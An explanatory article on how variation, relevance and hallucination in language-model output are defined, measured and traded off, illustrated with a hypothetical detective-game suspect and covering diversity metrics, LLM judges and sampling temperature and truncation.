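# Trade-offs between variation, relevance and hallucination in language-model output

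## What are variation, relevance and hallucination, and why score them separately?

A language model writes text by predicting the next word, one word at a time. It chooses each word partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Variation is how much the answers to one question differ. Relevance is how well an answer fits the question, the role and the situation. Hallucination is content that contradicts the material supplied to the model or the facts of the world. Evaluators score the three separately because a change that improves one score can make another worse.

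### One question put to four systems

In a hypothetical detective game, a language model plays a suspect named Lena, a bookkeeper. The game's writers have given the model a case file, which says that Lena played cards at her sister's apartment on Mill Road from eight until ten on the evening of the murder. A tester asks each of four systems "Where were you at nine?" five times.

| System | Some of its five answers | Variation | Relevance | Hallucination |
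|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating | "At my sister's, playing cards." (five times) | Low | High | None |
| Improvising | "At my sister's, losing at rummy." "Mill Road. Ask my sister, she kept score." | High | High | None |
| Contradicting | "At the movies, alone." "Asleep at home." "Working late at the office." | High | High | In every answer |
| Off-topic | "I keep books for a living." "My sister lives on Mill Road." | High | Low | None |

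The variation score separates only the repeating system from the other three, the relevance score only the off-topic one, and the hallucination score only the contradicting one. If the scores are averaged, these three systems tie because each does well on two of the three scores, even though a designer would have to fix each system differently.

Lena is a non-player character (NPC), a character that the game's software controls. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, which here means the rules of the game, the case file, the conversation so far and the player's question. The model gives every possible next word a probability, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This process is called sampling, and it is why asking the same question five times can produce five different answers. Temperature is a setting that controls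 how evenly the probability is spread across the possible words.

Designers can control what Lena says by storing her character in JSON, a standard text format of labelled fields. In *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (Figueiredo and Elumeze, 2025), one suspect has a field for his emotional state, with a list of player phrases that switch it from "anxious" to "defensive". Designers can also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software looks up relevant passages of the case file and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Rules, character facts and required formats are all constraints, meaning that they narrow the acceptable output.

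Other influences come from training, before a game designer starts work. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In post-training, they then train it on example answers and on rewards derived from people's preferences. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes these stages in turn.

### Variation and relevance

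Variation is a property of a set of answers, so one answer is not enough to measure it. Participants in *Beyond One Output* (2026), a study of how people work with prompts, said that one output can give a misleading picture of a model. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times to find the rare behaviors. Another complained that a single output from one model could just as well have come from a different model.

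Researchers more often call variation "diversity", and they have not agreed on what to count. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) found about 80 measures, under more than 100 names, in 188 papers. Lena's answers show one reason for the disagreement. The improvising system changes its wording and adds small details but keeps the same alibi, while the contradicting system changes the alibi. A measure that compares wording would score both systems highly, but one that counts distinct alibis would find only one in the improvising system's answers.

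High variation is also not good in itself. According to some of the work that Estève and colleagues surveyed, factual questions call for low diversity and storytelling calls for high diversity. The repeating system would be dull in the role of a suspect but would work well for giving train times.

Stability, a small spread in scores from one answer to the next, is easy to confuse with low variation. The contradicting system is completely stable on hallucination because all five of its answers fail. Readers therefore need to consider stability together with the average score.

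Relevance depends on the character's role as well as the question. A summary of the evidence would suit the detective's partner but not a suspect. If the writers wanted Lena to be evasive, some of the off-topic remarks might deserve a higher relevance score.

### Faithfulness errors and factuality errors

A faithfulness error contradicts the context given to the model, while a factuality error contradicts facts about the world. Huang and colleagues illustrate faithfulness errors with a summary that places the source of the Nile in the mountain ranges of central Africa, when the passage being summarized places it in the Great Lakes region. They illustrate factuality errors with an answer that credits Thomas Edison with inventing the first practical telephone.

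An answer can be false without being unfaithful to its source, and vice versa. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers "Paris", which is true but unfaithful to the document. The faithful answer, "Mars", would have been false.

Research on summaries made the distinction clearer. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to mark unsupported content in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the machine-written summaries contained some, though not all of it was wrong. One article covered the London mayoral race without giving the year of the election, and a model's summary correctly added "2016". Maynez and colleagues were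 willing to accept additions of this kind, but over 90% of the material the systems added from outside the article was wrong.

Researchers still disagree about whether factual mistakes should count as hallucinations. Bang and colleagues say they should not, and give the example of a model whose training data ended in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is out of date but matches what the model learned, so they class it as a factuality error, not a hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction, whereas *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, keeps "factual hallucination" as one of its labels. Using the term broadly does little harm as long as researchers state which kind of error they counted for each result.

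*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to make that statement precise. An evaluator first names a reference world, which is whatever determines what is true for the task, such as a document, a database or the state of a game. The evaluator then specifies which part of that world the model can see and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output hallucinates if at least one claim in it is false in the reference world. In the paper's example, a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. This reply is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage, but correct if it is the real world.

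Even when the reference world is fixed, a single hallucination rate can combine very different kinds of failure. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions about small simulated worlds whose state the software tracks exactly. In the grid-based worlds, GPT-5.5 had the lowest overall hallucination rate, 5.0%. It misreported what was directly in view only 0.4% of the time, but it was wrong 25.3% of the time about cause and effect, such as what an action would lead to.

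### Why a scripted lie is not a hallucination

If the case file instead makes Lena the murderer, with instructions to claim that she was at her sister's, then "At my sister's, playing cards" is false within the story. But the script calls for that lie, so the line contradicts nothing that the model was told to uphold. A suspect's line should therefore be checked against the script, including its instructions to lie. In the game that Figueiredo and Elumeze built, a suspect called Mark correctly follows his script when he falsely confesses to a murder that his lover Sarah committed.

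Rahmati and Zhao (2026) needed a working version of this rule for *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games*, because their suspect is supposed to deceive the player. They counted an unscripted claim as a hallucination if it broke the logic of the story, contradicted the source material or gave the player a clue that could not be investigated. When a player asked the suspect where he had been at the time of the incident, he said he had stopped at a 24-hour depot on the edge of town. The game contains no depot, so the player could not check the claim. Invented alibis like this made up 57.9% of the 152 hallucinations in the version of the game that ran on a single model with an ordinary prompt. Harmless inventions, such as a hobby or a childhood memory, did not count. Lena's rummy would not count either, since the file mentions cards without naming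 the game.

A game may allow some characters to lie but not others. The prompts in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026) forbid innocent characters from lying or adding to their backgrounds, but encourage the murderer to lie as long as the lies are consistent with each other and plausible within the story. The same sentence could therefore be an error from one character and good play from another. *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* (2023) similarly describes most of the deception by model-controlled players in Werewolf, a party game of hidden identities, as rational play, such as a werewolf claiming to be a villager.

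A suspect who confesses too early is harder to classify, because the confession is true in the story but ruins the game. Rahmati and Zhao counted true facts revealed too soon as pacing failures, not hallucinations. Huang and colleagues classify errors differently and treat ignoring an instruction as a faithfulness error. In one of their examples, a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies, in English, that the capital is Paris. *HalluScore* likewise labels a misreading of the question a faithfulness hallucination.

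Under those rules, the off-topic system in the table would count as hallucinating in all five answers, and its relevance and hallucination scores would get worse together because both measured the same fault. The definitions would therefore create a link between the two scores. It is cleaner to count a true remark that doesn't address the question as a failure of relevance alone. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* supports this choice, since it classes an answer as an instruction-following error when the model's beliefs are correct but it ignores the goal.

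### How researchers came to separate quality from diversity

Scoring variation separately from other qualities is older than chatbots. In *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) argued that the two usual ways of evaluating generated text, human and statistical, each miss some faults. Human raters notice bad sentences, but they see only one sentence at a time. They cannot tell whether a model has copied its sentences from its training data, and they would give full marks to a model that repeats the same few good sentences.

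The other usual method was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote. The evaluator takes the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to each word that actually came next, then inverts it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. A lack of diversity greatly increases perplexity. If a model gives zero probability to even one sentence in the test set, its perplexity is infinite. Poor quality has a much smaller effect. If a model produces gibberish half of the time and is otherwise excellent, the probability it gives to each real sentence falls by half, which raises perplexity by less than 4% for a sentence of 20 words.

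Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang combined the two kinds of evidence in a measure called HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation). A classifier is given a sentence that is equally likely to come from a person or from the model, and it predicts which. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so a score of 1 means that the classifier can do no better than chance, and a score of 0 means that it is always right.

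The best possible classifier needs only two numbers for each sentence: how likely people are to write it in that context and how likely the model is to write it. It picks whichever source is more likely. The model's probability can be computed directly. To estimate the human probability, Hashimoto and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers how typical the sentence was and averaged their ratings, which had a correlation of 0.92 with the real frequency of sentences on Reddit. Running the classifier on the human ratings alone gives a quality score, HUSE-Q. If adding the model's probabilities makes the classifier more accurate, the extra accuracy must come from a lack of diversity that the raters could not see. The diversity score is therefore HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q.

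Lowering the temperature of a model that wrote replies to Reddit comments from 1.0 to 0.7 raised quality from 0.56 to 0.92 but reduced diversity from 1.00 to 0.57. Human ratings alone would have shown a large improvement, but the HUSE score, which combines quality and diversity, fell from 0.56 to 0.49. A headline-writing model showed the same pattern more strongly, with diversity falling from 0.95 to 0.34.

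Later work defined quality and diversity separately. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) defined quality as the average human rating and diversity as entropy, which measures how unpredictable the output is, and gave diversity a weight that depends on the task. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) still reports separate scores, on the grounds that good individual outputs and a varied set of outputs are different requirements.

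However, "quality" in this sense is too coarse a measure for Lena. A crowdworker who had not read the case file would find "Asleep at home" a typical reply. The same crowdworker would probably give "I keep books for a living" a low rating, but the rating would not show whether the reply was irrelevant or false. Separate scores for relevance and hallucination show the difference. Figueiredo and Elumeze scored their characters on both, and on variation. They concluded that tighter prompts made one role steadier and left others less able to improvise.

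Such a conclusion depends on what caused what. In the temperature experiment, the model stayed the same and only one setting changed, so that setting caused both the gain in quality and the loss of diversity. Another way of reaching the same quality might still have lost less diversity. When two systems differ in several ways, a gain and a loss may have separate causes. A designer who tries to fix the contradicting system's false alibis could end up with the repeating system or the improvising one. The question is when the fix itself reduces variation, and when the loss comes from something else that changed at the same time.

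## How is each dimension measured, and do the measures agree?

Evaluators can compute variation with a formula, but they score relevance and hallucination by comparing each answer with a reference such as the question, a case file or the facts. Variation formulas count different things, so a model can score higher on one and lower on another. Errors also raise most variation scores, because wrong answers usually differ from right ones.

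### Formulas for variation

A hypothetical system playing Lena gives four answers to "Where were you at nine?":

- "Playing cards at my sister's."
- "At my sister's, playing cards."
- "At the movies, alone."
- "Alone, at the movies."

The wording changes every time, but there are only two alibis.

The distinct n-gram score measures how varied the wording is. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the score is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. The four answers contain 18 words, 8 of them different, so the score for single words is 8/18, or 0.44. They contain 14 pairs of neighboring words, 9 of them different, so the score for pairs is 9/14, or 0.64.

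Long texts do worse on this measure because common words keep coming back. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, correct for length. They divide the number of different n-grams, U, by the number to expect from drawing all T n-grams at random from a vocabulary of V entries:

Adjusted score = U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

With a vocabulary of 50,000, the expected number of distinct words for Lena's 18 words is almost exactly 18, so the correction has almost no effect. For 16 stories of 1,000 words each, the expected number is about 13,700, compared with 16,000 words in total.

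Embedding distance measures meaning. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers (an embedding, e), and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. For K answers, the score is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs:

D = 1 − (2 / (K(K − 1))) × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), with the sum running over all pairs i < j

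If two wordings of the same alibi have a similarity of 1 and wordings of different alibis have a similarity of 0.6, then two of the six pairs have a distance of 0 and four have a distance of 0.4. The average distance is 0.27.

The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. Estève and colleagues describe this way of reading a score in ecology, where a diversity of 3 means that a community is as diverse as one with three equally common species. To compute the Vendi score, the evaluator puts the similarities into a K-by-K table, divides every entry by K and finds the table's eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1:

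Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

For Lena's answers, the eigenvalues are 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0, and the score is 1.65. It would be 2 if the two alibis had nothing in common.

Karouzos and colleagues also use a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which estimates the probability that one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, they subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication and average the result over both orders. The variation score is 1 minus the mean over all pairs. It is 0 if all the answers imply each other, 1 if they are unrelated, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh agreement. Lena's two pairs of rewordings count as +1 each and the four pairs of conflicting alibis as −1 each, so her score is 1.33. A system that kept one alibi and added harmless details would stay at or below 1.

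Another approach is to give each answer a label, such as its topic, and measure how evenly the answers spread over the labels. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, define topic diversity in this way, where P is the share of answers with a given label:

Topic diversity = −Σ P log P / log(number of labels)

Lena's two alibis each appear half of the time, so she gets the maximum score of 1. A system that split its answers evenly among ten alibis would also get 1, because the formula measures only what Estève and colleagues call balance (how evenly the items fill the categories). They separate balance from variety (how many categories there are) and disparity (how much the categories differ). Yun and colleagues report some scores above 4, which the formula doesn't allow, so they probably left out the division for those tasks.

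### Variation between models

All of these formulas can compare one model's answers with each other. Whether different models give the same answers is a different question. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of more than 70 models, reports repetition within a model and similarity between models separately.

Answer surprisal measures how unusual a model's answers are among those of other models. The surprisal of an answer is −log₂ p, where p is the share of the other models' answers that match it. If half of the other models' answers place Lena at her sister's and a quarter place her at the movies, those alibis have surprisals of 1 bit and 2 bits. The system above uses both equally, so it averages 1.5 bits. A system that always said "at the movies" would average 2 bits, even though its answers never varied.

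In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) used surprisal to score one-word answers to requests such as "Name a tree," to which 94% of the answers were oak. Parikh also measured variation within each model by dividing the number of different answers by the number of samples. Claude Fable 5 tended to name gouda when asked for a cheese, though gouda was not the most common choice. Such a habit raises surprisal but lowers variation within the model. When the prompt asked for JSON, average surprisal fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, but the within-model score hardly changed, from 0.42 to 0.39. This means the models became more like each other without repeating themselves much more.

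A model's surprisal can also rise when its own answers haven't changed, because the other models have converged on a different answer. Parikh found that this explained the largest increase under JSON, which was Llama 4 Maverick's. Variation within the model is the relevant kind for a claim about how a prompt affects one game character.

Similarity scores also need a sensible baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. That is a weak baseline, because answers to the same prompt share a topic and would be more alike anyway. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that much of the measured similarity came from answering the same prompt, although some remained under a stricter baseline.

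### Opposite results from the same stories

Karouzos and colleagues applied several of these measures to Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the researchers removed that reasoning before scoring. Each model wrote 16 stories for each of 500 prompts.

| Measure of variation | Base model | Think |
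|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams, adjusted for length | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Embedding distance | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Vendi score | 6.9 | about 2.6 |
| NLI score | 1.16 | 1.12 |

Variation in wording more than tripled, while variation in meaning fell by almost two thirds. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that post-trained models use varied vocabulary to express much the same content. The Vendi score also fell, but this is not independent evidence, because the score uses the same similarities as the embedding distance. The NLI score barely changed, so the stories still made conflicting claims, as different stories normally do.

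The contrast may partly come from repetition within individual stories. The n-gram score pools the words of all 16 stories, so one story that repeats a phrase lowers the score just as two similar stories do. Base models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures, and this study used a temperature of 0.6, below the 1.0 recommended for the base model.

Yun and colleagues preferred embedding distance for most tasks because Tevet and Berant had found it more effective than n-gram measures. For Lena, however, the best result might be varied wording with a constant alibi, which would give a high n-gram score and a low NLI score. Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. Yun and colleagues used a different embedding model from Karouzos and colleagues, took 10 answers per prompt instead of 16, and set the temperature to 1.0.

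### Relevance

Relevance has no comparable formula. Researchers usually ask people to rate answers on a scale, often from 1 to 5, and average the ratings. Raters can disagree a great deal. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) reanalyzed human ratings of whole dialogues on several qualities and found that agreement between one rater and the average of the others was only 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

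Careful raters can also disagree. As Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, a rating criterion can have several valid readings. One rater may mark Lena's "I keep books for a living" as irrelevant, and another may accept it as a suspect's evasion. The average of their ratings would suggest a half-relevant answer, which neither of them meant.

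An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's answers on a written scale. *FURINA* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a role-playing benchmark, splits reply quality into five dimensions, including use of context and handling of multi-turn conversations. Its judge compares each reply with one from a fixed reference model. The best of the three judges tested had an average correlation of about 0.63 with human scores.

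A program can check some requirements without a judge. IFEval, a benchmark that Karouzos and colleagues used, measures how often a model follows format instructions that software can verify. A similar test for Lena might require fewer than 20 words and a mention of her sister. "My sister lives on Mill Road" passes both checks but doesn't answer the question, so such checks can replace only part of a relevance score.

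### Hallucination

An evaluator can look for faithfulness errors automatically by giving an NLI classifier the case file as the first text and the answer as the second. The classifier should label "At the movies, alone" a contradiction. Because NLI classifiers learn from single sentences, the evaluator has to split a long file into sentences and may miss a contradiction that depends on several of them. For a scripted lie, the first text should be the script's version of events.

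Inventions are harder to detect, since the file neither supports them nor rules them out. Lena's game of rummy would be classed as neutral, and so would the nonexistent depot in Rahmati and Zhao's detective game, although only the depot sends the player after a false clue. Counting neutral claims as errors would wrongly penalize the rummy game, but ignoring them would miss the depot.

Contradictions between answers can reveal a false one even without a case file. Lena cannot have been both at her sister's and at the movies at nine, so at least one of the two alibis must be false. But the NLI variation score counts the same contradiction as diversity. On questions about contested topics, Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether contradictory answers reflected several viewpoints or incoherence. Agreement between answers doesn't prove them true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about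 common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers made the Olmo 3 models less accurate than taking a single answer.

Another check is whether characters use only what they are allowed to know. If Lena names the murder weapon before anyone has told her about it, she may not contradict the case file, but she has used knowledge she shouldn't have. To catch this, an evaluator needs a list of what each character knows at each point in the story and has to look for claims that depend on anything else. The character profiles in *FURINA* provide some of this information. Each fact in them can be labelled public or private, and the software hides a character's private facts from the other characters. This prevents some leaks, but a model can still guess a secret or reproduce it from a published story, so the check remains useful.

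To measure factuality errors, the evaluator splits an answer into claims and compares each one with a trusted source. The error rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated per claim or per answer. If every answer contains ten claims and one of them is false, the rate is 10% per claim but 100% per answer. Saying less also lowers the error rate, because an answer like "I don't remember" makes no false claim about the subject. The hallucination rate can therefore fall while answers become less relevant.

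### How wrong answers raise variation

A wrong answer usually differs from the right ones, so it adds to the variation score. For example, Lena gives five answers. Three are correct and differ only in detail, and two are false alibis. The embedding distance is 0.2 for each of the three pairs of correct answers and 0.7 for each of the seven pairs that include a false one, so the average is 0.55. The designer then tries two ways of removing the errors.

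| Lena's five answers | Variation, all answers | Variation, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Original: three correct, two false | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Repaired, still improvising: five correct, different details | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Repaired, now repeating: the same correct answer five times | 0 | 0 |

The improvising repair removes only the errors and leaves the correct answers as varied as before, yet variation falls by almost two thirds on the usual measure. The repeating repair removes both the errors and the differences among correct answers.

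Karouzos and colleagues make the same distinction. They compute the embedding distance over all answers and again over only the correct ones, then divide the drop among correct answers by the drop among all answers. For the repeating repair, these drops are 0.20 and 0.55, so 36% of the lost variation was among correct answers. Across the six Olmo 3 tasks with checkable answers, this share ranged from less than 10% to 83%.

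The method needs at least two correct answers to a question, so a weak model and a strong one may be compared on partly different questions. The Vendi score adds another distortion because it cannot exceed the number of answers scored, a limit that average embedding distance does not have. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the Olmo 3 base model gave about 8.5 correct answers out of 16 and the post-trained models gave about 15, so the base model's highest possible Vendi score was lower.

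Irrelevant answers distort variation as well. The irrelevant answer "I keep books for a living" is true of Lena, so a filter that checks only correctness would keep it. Parikh found a similar problem when asking models to reply in CSV, a simple table format. One model, Granite, produced valid CSV only about 1% of the time, and its stray words looked like original answers and raised its surprisal by 1.49 bits. When calculating each format's effect, Parikh therefore left out models that used the requested format less than 90% of the time.

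A program can filter out wrong math answers or malformed CSV. Deciding which stories or conversational replies are acceptable requires judgment, which researchers increasingly leave to an LLM.

### How reliable are LLM judges?

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), the judge agreed with human annotators 89.9% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. Simple percentages can flatter a judge, though, because two raters who guessed would sometimes agree too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, then:

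κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges with about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where people had picked the better of two chatbot replies, the judges matched the human choice 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. That correction alone cannot explain the whole gap, because with two equally common options, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. Norman and colleagues left ties out of the percentages, and if they included them in kappa, that would explain at least some of the difference.

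LLM judges do better when there is a right answer than when they rate creativity. On JudgeBench, which has objectively correct labels, the best judge reached a kappa of 0.88, but the worst reached only 0.27. For creativity, *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.16 between LLM and human scores. In *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), the judge's ratings of how surprising an idea was had an agreement coefficient of 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.77 between two people.

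Judges may also favor typical answers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research showing that judges favor text they wrote themselves, and later work linking this to how familiar the text is. Parikh likewise cites evidence that judges favor the most common answers, and avoided using a judge partly for that reason. If the preference is strong, an unusual but good answer would raise variation and lose points for quality, so a study that measures variation with embeddings and quality with a judge could find a trade-off that the judge created.

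Absolute scores depend on which model is the judge. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges grade student essays. On a set of Brazilian essays graded on a 1,000-point scale, all the judges' scores correlated similarly with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the scores by 133 points. A researcher who changed judges halfway through an experiment could mistake the drop for a decline in essay quality.

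Repeating the judgment doesn't solve this. Sunkavalli found that averaging several runs made scores more consistent but not more accurate. Judges' scores can also misrepresent how stable a character is. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), scores bunched near the top of the scale, and even the best judges departed from their own most common rating about a quarter of the time. Bunching can hide real variation in a character, and the judge's inconsistency can add variation that isn't there.

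Adding a second automatic judge is a limited check, because judges can agree with each other and still disagree with people. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared four automatic judges on whole dialogues, the judges' average agreement was 0.61 with each other but only 0.35 with the human ratings. Noisy human ratings probably explain part of that gap, since the raters agreed little among themselves. That explanation is weaker for a set of learner essays, where the human raters' agreement with each other was 0.50 but the judges' agreement with the human scores was only 0.18.

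Scoring several dimensions at once also risks a halo effect, in which a good or bad overall impression affects every score. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found that judges' scores on supposedly separate criteria largely rose and fell together. Sunkavalli measured the effect as the correlation that remained between an essay's sub-scores after accounting for its overall quality and the judge's severity. In a test of six cheaper judges, asking for each score in a separate request cut the typical correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. Sunkavalli found no good evidence that the halo effect is stronger in LLM judges than in trained people.

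Individual verdicts can change too. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared verdicts on medical answers when the judge saw the criteria one at a time and all together. For Qwen3-32B, 89% of the individual verdicts matched, but because an answer could have up to ten criteria, the whole set of verdicts matched for only 36% of the answers. Random noise was not the main cause, because the judge almost always gave the same verdict when it repeated the same task.

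The halo effect and the preference for typical answers can bias a study in opposite directions. When one judge scores variation, relevance and hallucination together, a good score on one can raise the others, which can hide a real trade-off. If a formula measures variation but a judge who prefers typical answers scores relevance, the study can find a trade-off that doesn't exist. Scoring each dimension in a separate request reduces the halo effect but doesn't remove the preference for typical answers. Researchers need human ratings of unusual but correct answers to detect that preference.

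## Why does random sampling tie variation to error?

A language model gives some probability to false words as well as valid ones. Raising the temperature moves probability from the most likely words to all the others. This makes answers more varied and, if the most likely word was valid, more often false. The added errors come from using temperature to increase variation, because a model that spread its probability more evenly over the valid words would vary more without making more errors. However, in tests on recent models, temperatures between 0 and 1 had little effect on hallucination rates.

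### How temperature changes the odds

At each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. It then samples one token according to those probabilities.

The temperature, T, divides every score before this conversion. The effect is the same as raising each probability p to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1:

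pᵢ at temperature T = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favor the most likely tokens, and as the temperature approaches 0, the software always picks the top one, which researchers call greedy decoding. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even, until every token is equally likely at the extreme.

Suppose Lena has said "I was at my sister's, playing" and only four words can come next. "Cards", "rummy" and "whist" have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10, and all three are valid because the case file doesn't name the game. "Tennis" has a probability of 0.05 and contradicts the file. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the probabilities become 0.36, 0.0625, 0.01 and 0.0025. Dividing by their sum, 0.435, leaves "tennis" with a probability of about 0.006. The chance that two samples differ is 1 minus the sum of the squared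 probabilities.

| Setting | Cards | Rummy | Whist | Tennis (false) | Chance that two samples differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 82.8% | 14.4% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.29 |
| T = 1 | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 0.57 |
| T = 2 | 42.7% | 27.6% | 17.4% | 12.3% | 0.70 |
| Valid words made equally likely, T = 1 | 31.7% | 31.7% | 31.7% | 5% | 0.70 |

Raising T from 1 to 2 increases variation from 0.57 to 0.70 and more than doubles the error rate. The last row has the same variation, but its error rate is still 5%. Changing the temperature cannot produce that row because the formula uses only a word's probability, not whether the word is correct. A higher temperature makes both "whist" and "tennis" more probable because both were unlikely.

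Errors also account for some of the variation at T = 2. Among valid answers, two samples differ with probability 0.62 at T = 2 and 0.67 in the last row.

Small error rates add up over a long answer. If Lena's reply contained ten independent choices like this one, the chance of at least one false word would be about 6% at T = 0.5, 40% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2.

### Cutting off unlikely words

Truncation methods remove unlikely words before the draw:

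- Top-k sampling keeps the k likeliest words.
- Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked words whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p sampling keeps every word whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top word's. The cutoff is therefore stricter when the model strongly favors one word.

For Lena's four words, top-k with k = 3, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 and min-p with a fraction of 0.1 all remove "tennis" and keep the other three. Two samples then differ with probability 0.52. Raising the temperature to 2 after the cut increases this to 0.62 and still produces no errors.

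The cutoff works only because the false word ranks last. If "tennis" had a probability of 0.10 and "whist" had 0.05, any cutoff that removed "tennis" would remove "whist" too. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this a failure of order calibration, meaning that the model does not reliably rank valid tokens above invalid ones.

They demonstrated this by starting a story with "In", forcing Qwen3.5-35B to continue with tokens from different places in its ranking, and letting it finish each story greedily. An LLM judge then scored the results out of 10. The token ranked 201st led to a story set in "Obsidian City", which scored 10. The one ranked 208th produced "Ineeded to write a story, so I did", which scored 7, below the threshold of 9 for a valid text. But the token ranked 35,007th, "Darth", led to another story that scored 10. No single rank cutoff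 could keep both good stories and drop the bad one. The judge's verdicts on validity matched human labels about 81% of the time, so some of its verdicts are probably wrong.

A model can also rank the tokens correctly but give nearly all the probability to a few of them. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call this a failure of shape calibration, and report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. To separate the two failures, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to name a random US state and applied a cutoff rule that used the correct number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens those were. With the right temperature, this rule produced only real states and made them all equally likely. The model had therefore ranked the valid tokens first, and ordinary truncation methods fell short because they cut the list in the wrong place. The rule fell short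 when the task was to produce random numbers with a limit on their sum, which suggests that valid and invalid tokens were mixed together in the ranking.

### Comparing methods along a curve

Changing the temperature or truncation settings can trade some quality for diversity, so comparing two methods at one setting each can be misleading. Researchers instead run each method at many settings and plot quality against diversity. The Pareto frontier consists of the settings where no other setting does better on one score without doing worse on the other.

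If temperature is the only control, the first three rows of Lena's table are all on the frontier. Adding the last row takes T = 2 off the frontier, because the last row has the same variation with fewer errors. Keeping the top three words and then applying T = 2 gives a variation of 0.62 with no errors, which beats both T = 0.5 and T = 1. A measured frontier therefore shows the best systems tried so far, and a new method can move it.

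The first large comparisons date from 2020 and used GPT-2, a small model by today's standards. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* uses over 38,000 paired crowdworker ratings of texts from 20 combinations of sampling method and setting. When methods were compared at equal entropy, there was almost no difference in quality at high diversity. At low diversity, nucleus sampling gave the best quality, followed by top-k and then temperature. Unmodified sampling had the highest diversity and the lowest quality.

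However, choosing likelier text improved quality only up to a point. The sentences the model gave the highest probability were often repetitive, and raters scored them poorly. The researchers named this the likelihood trap.

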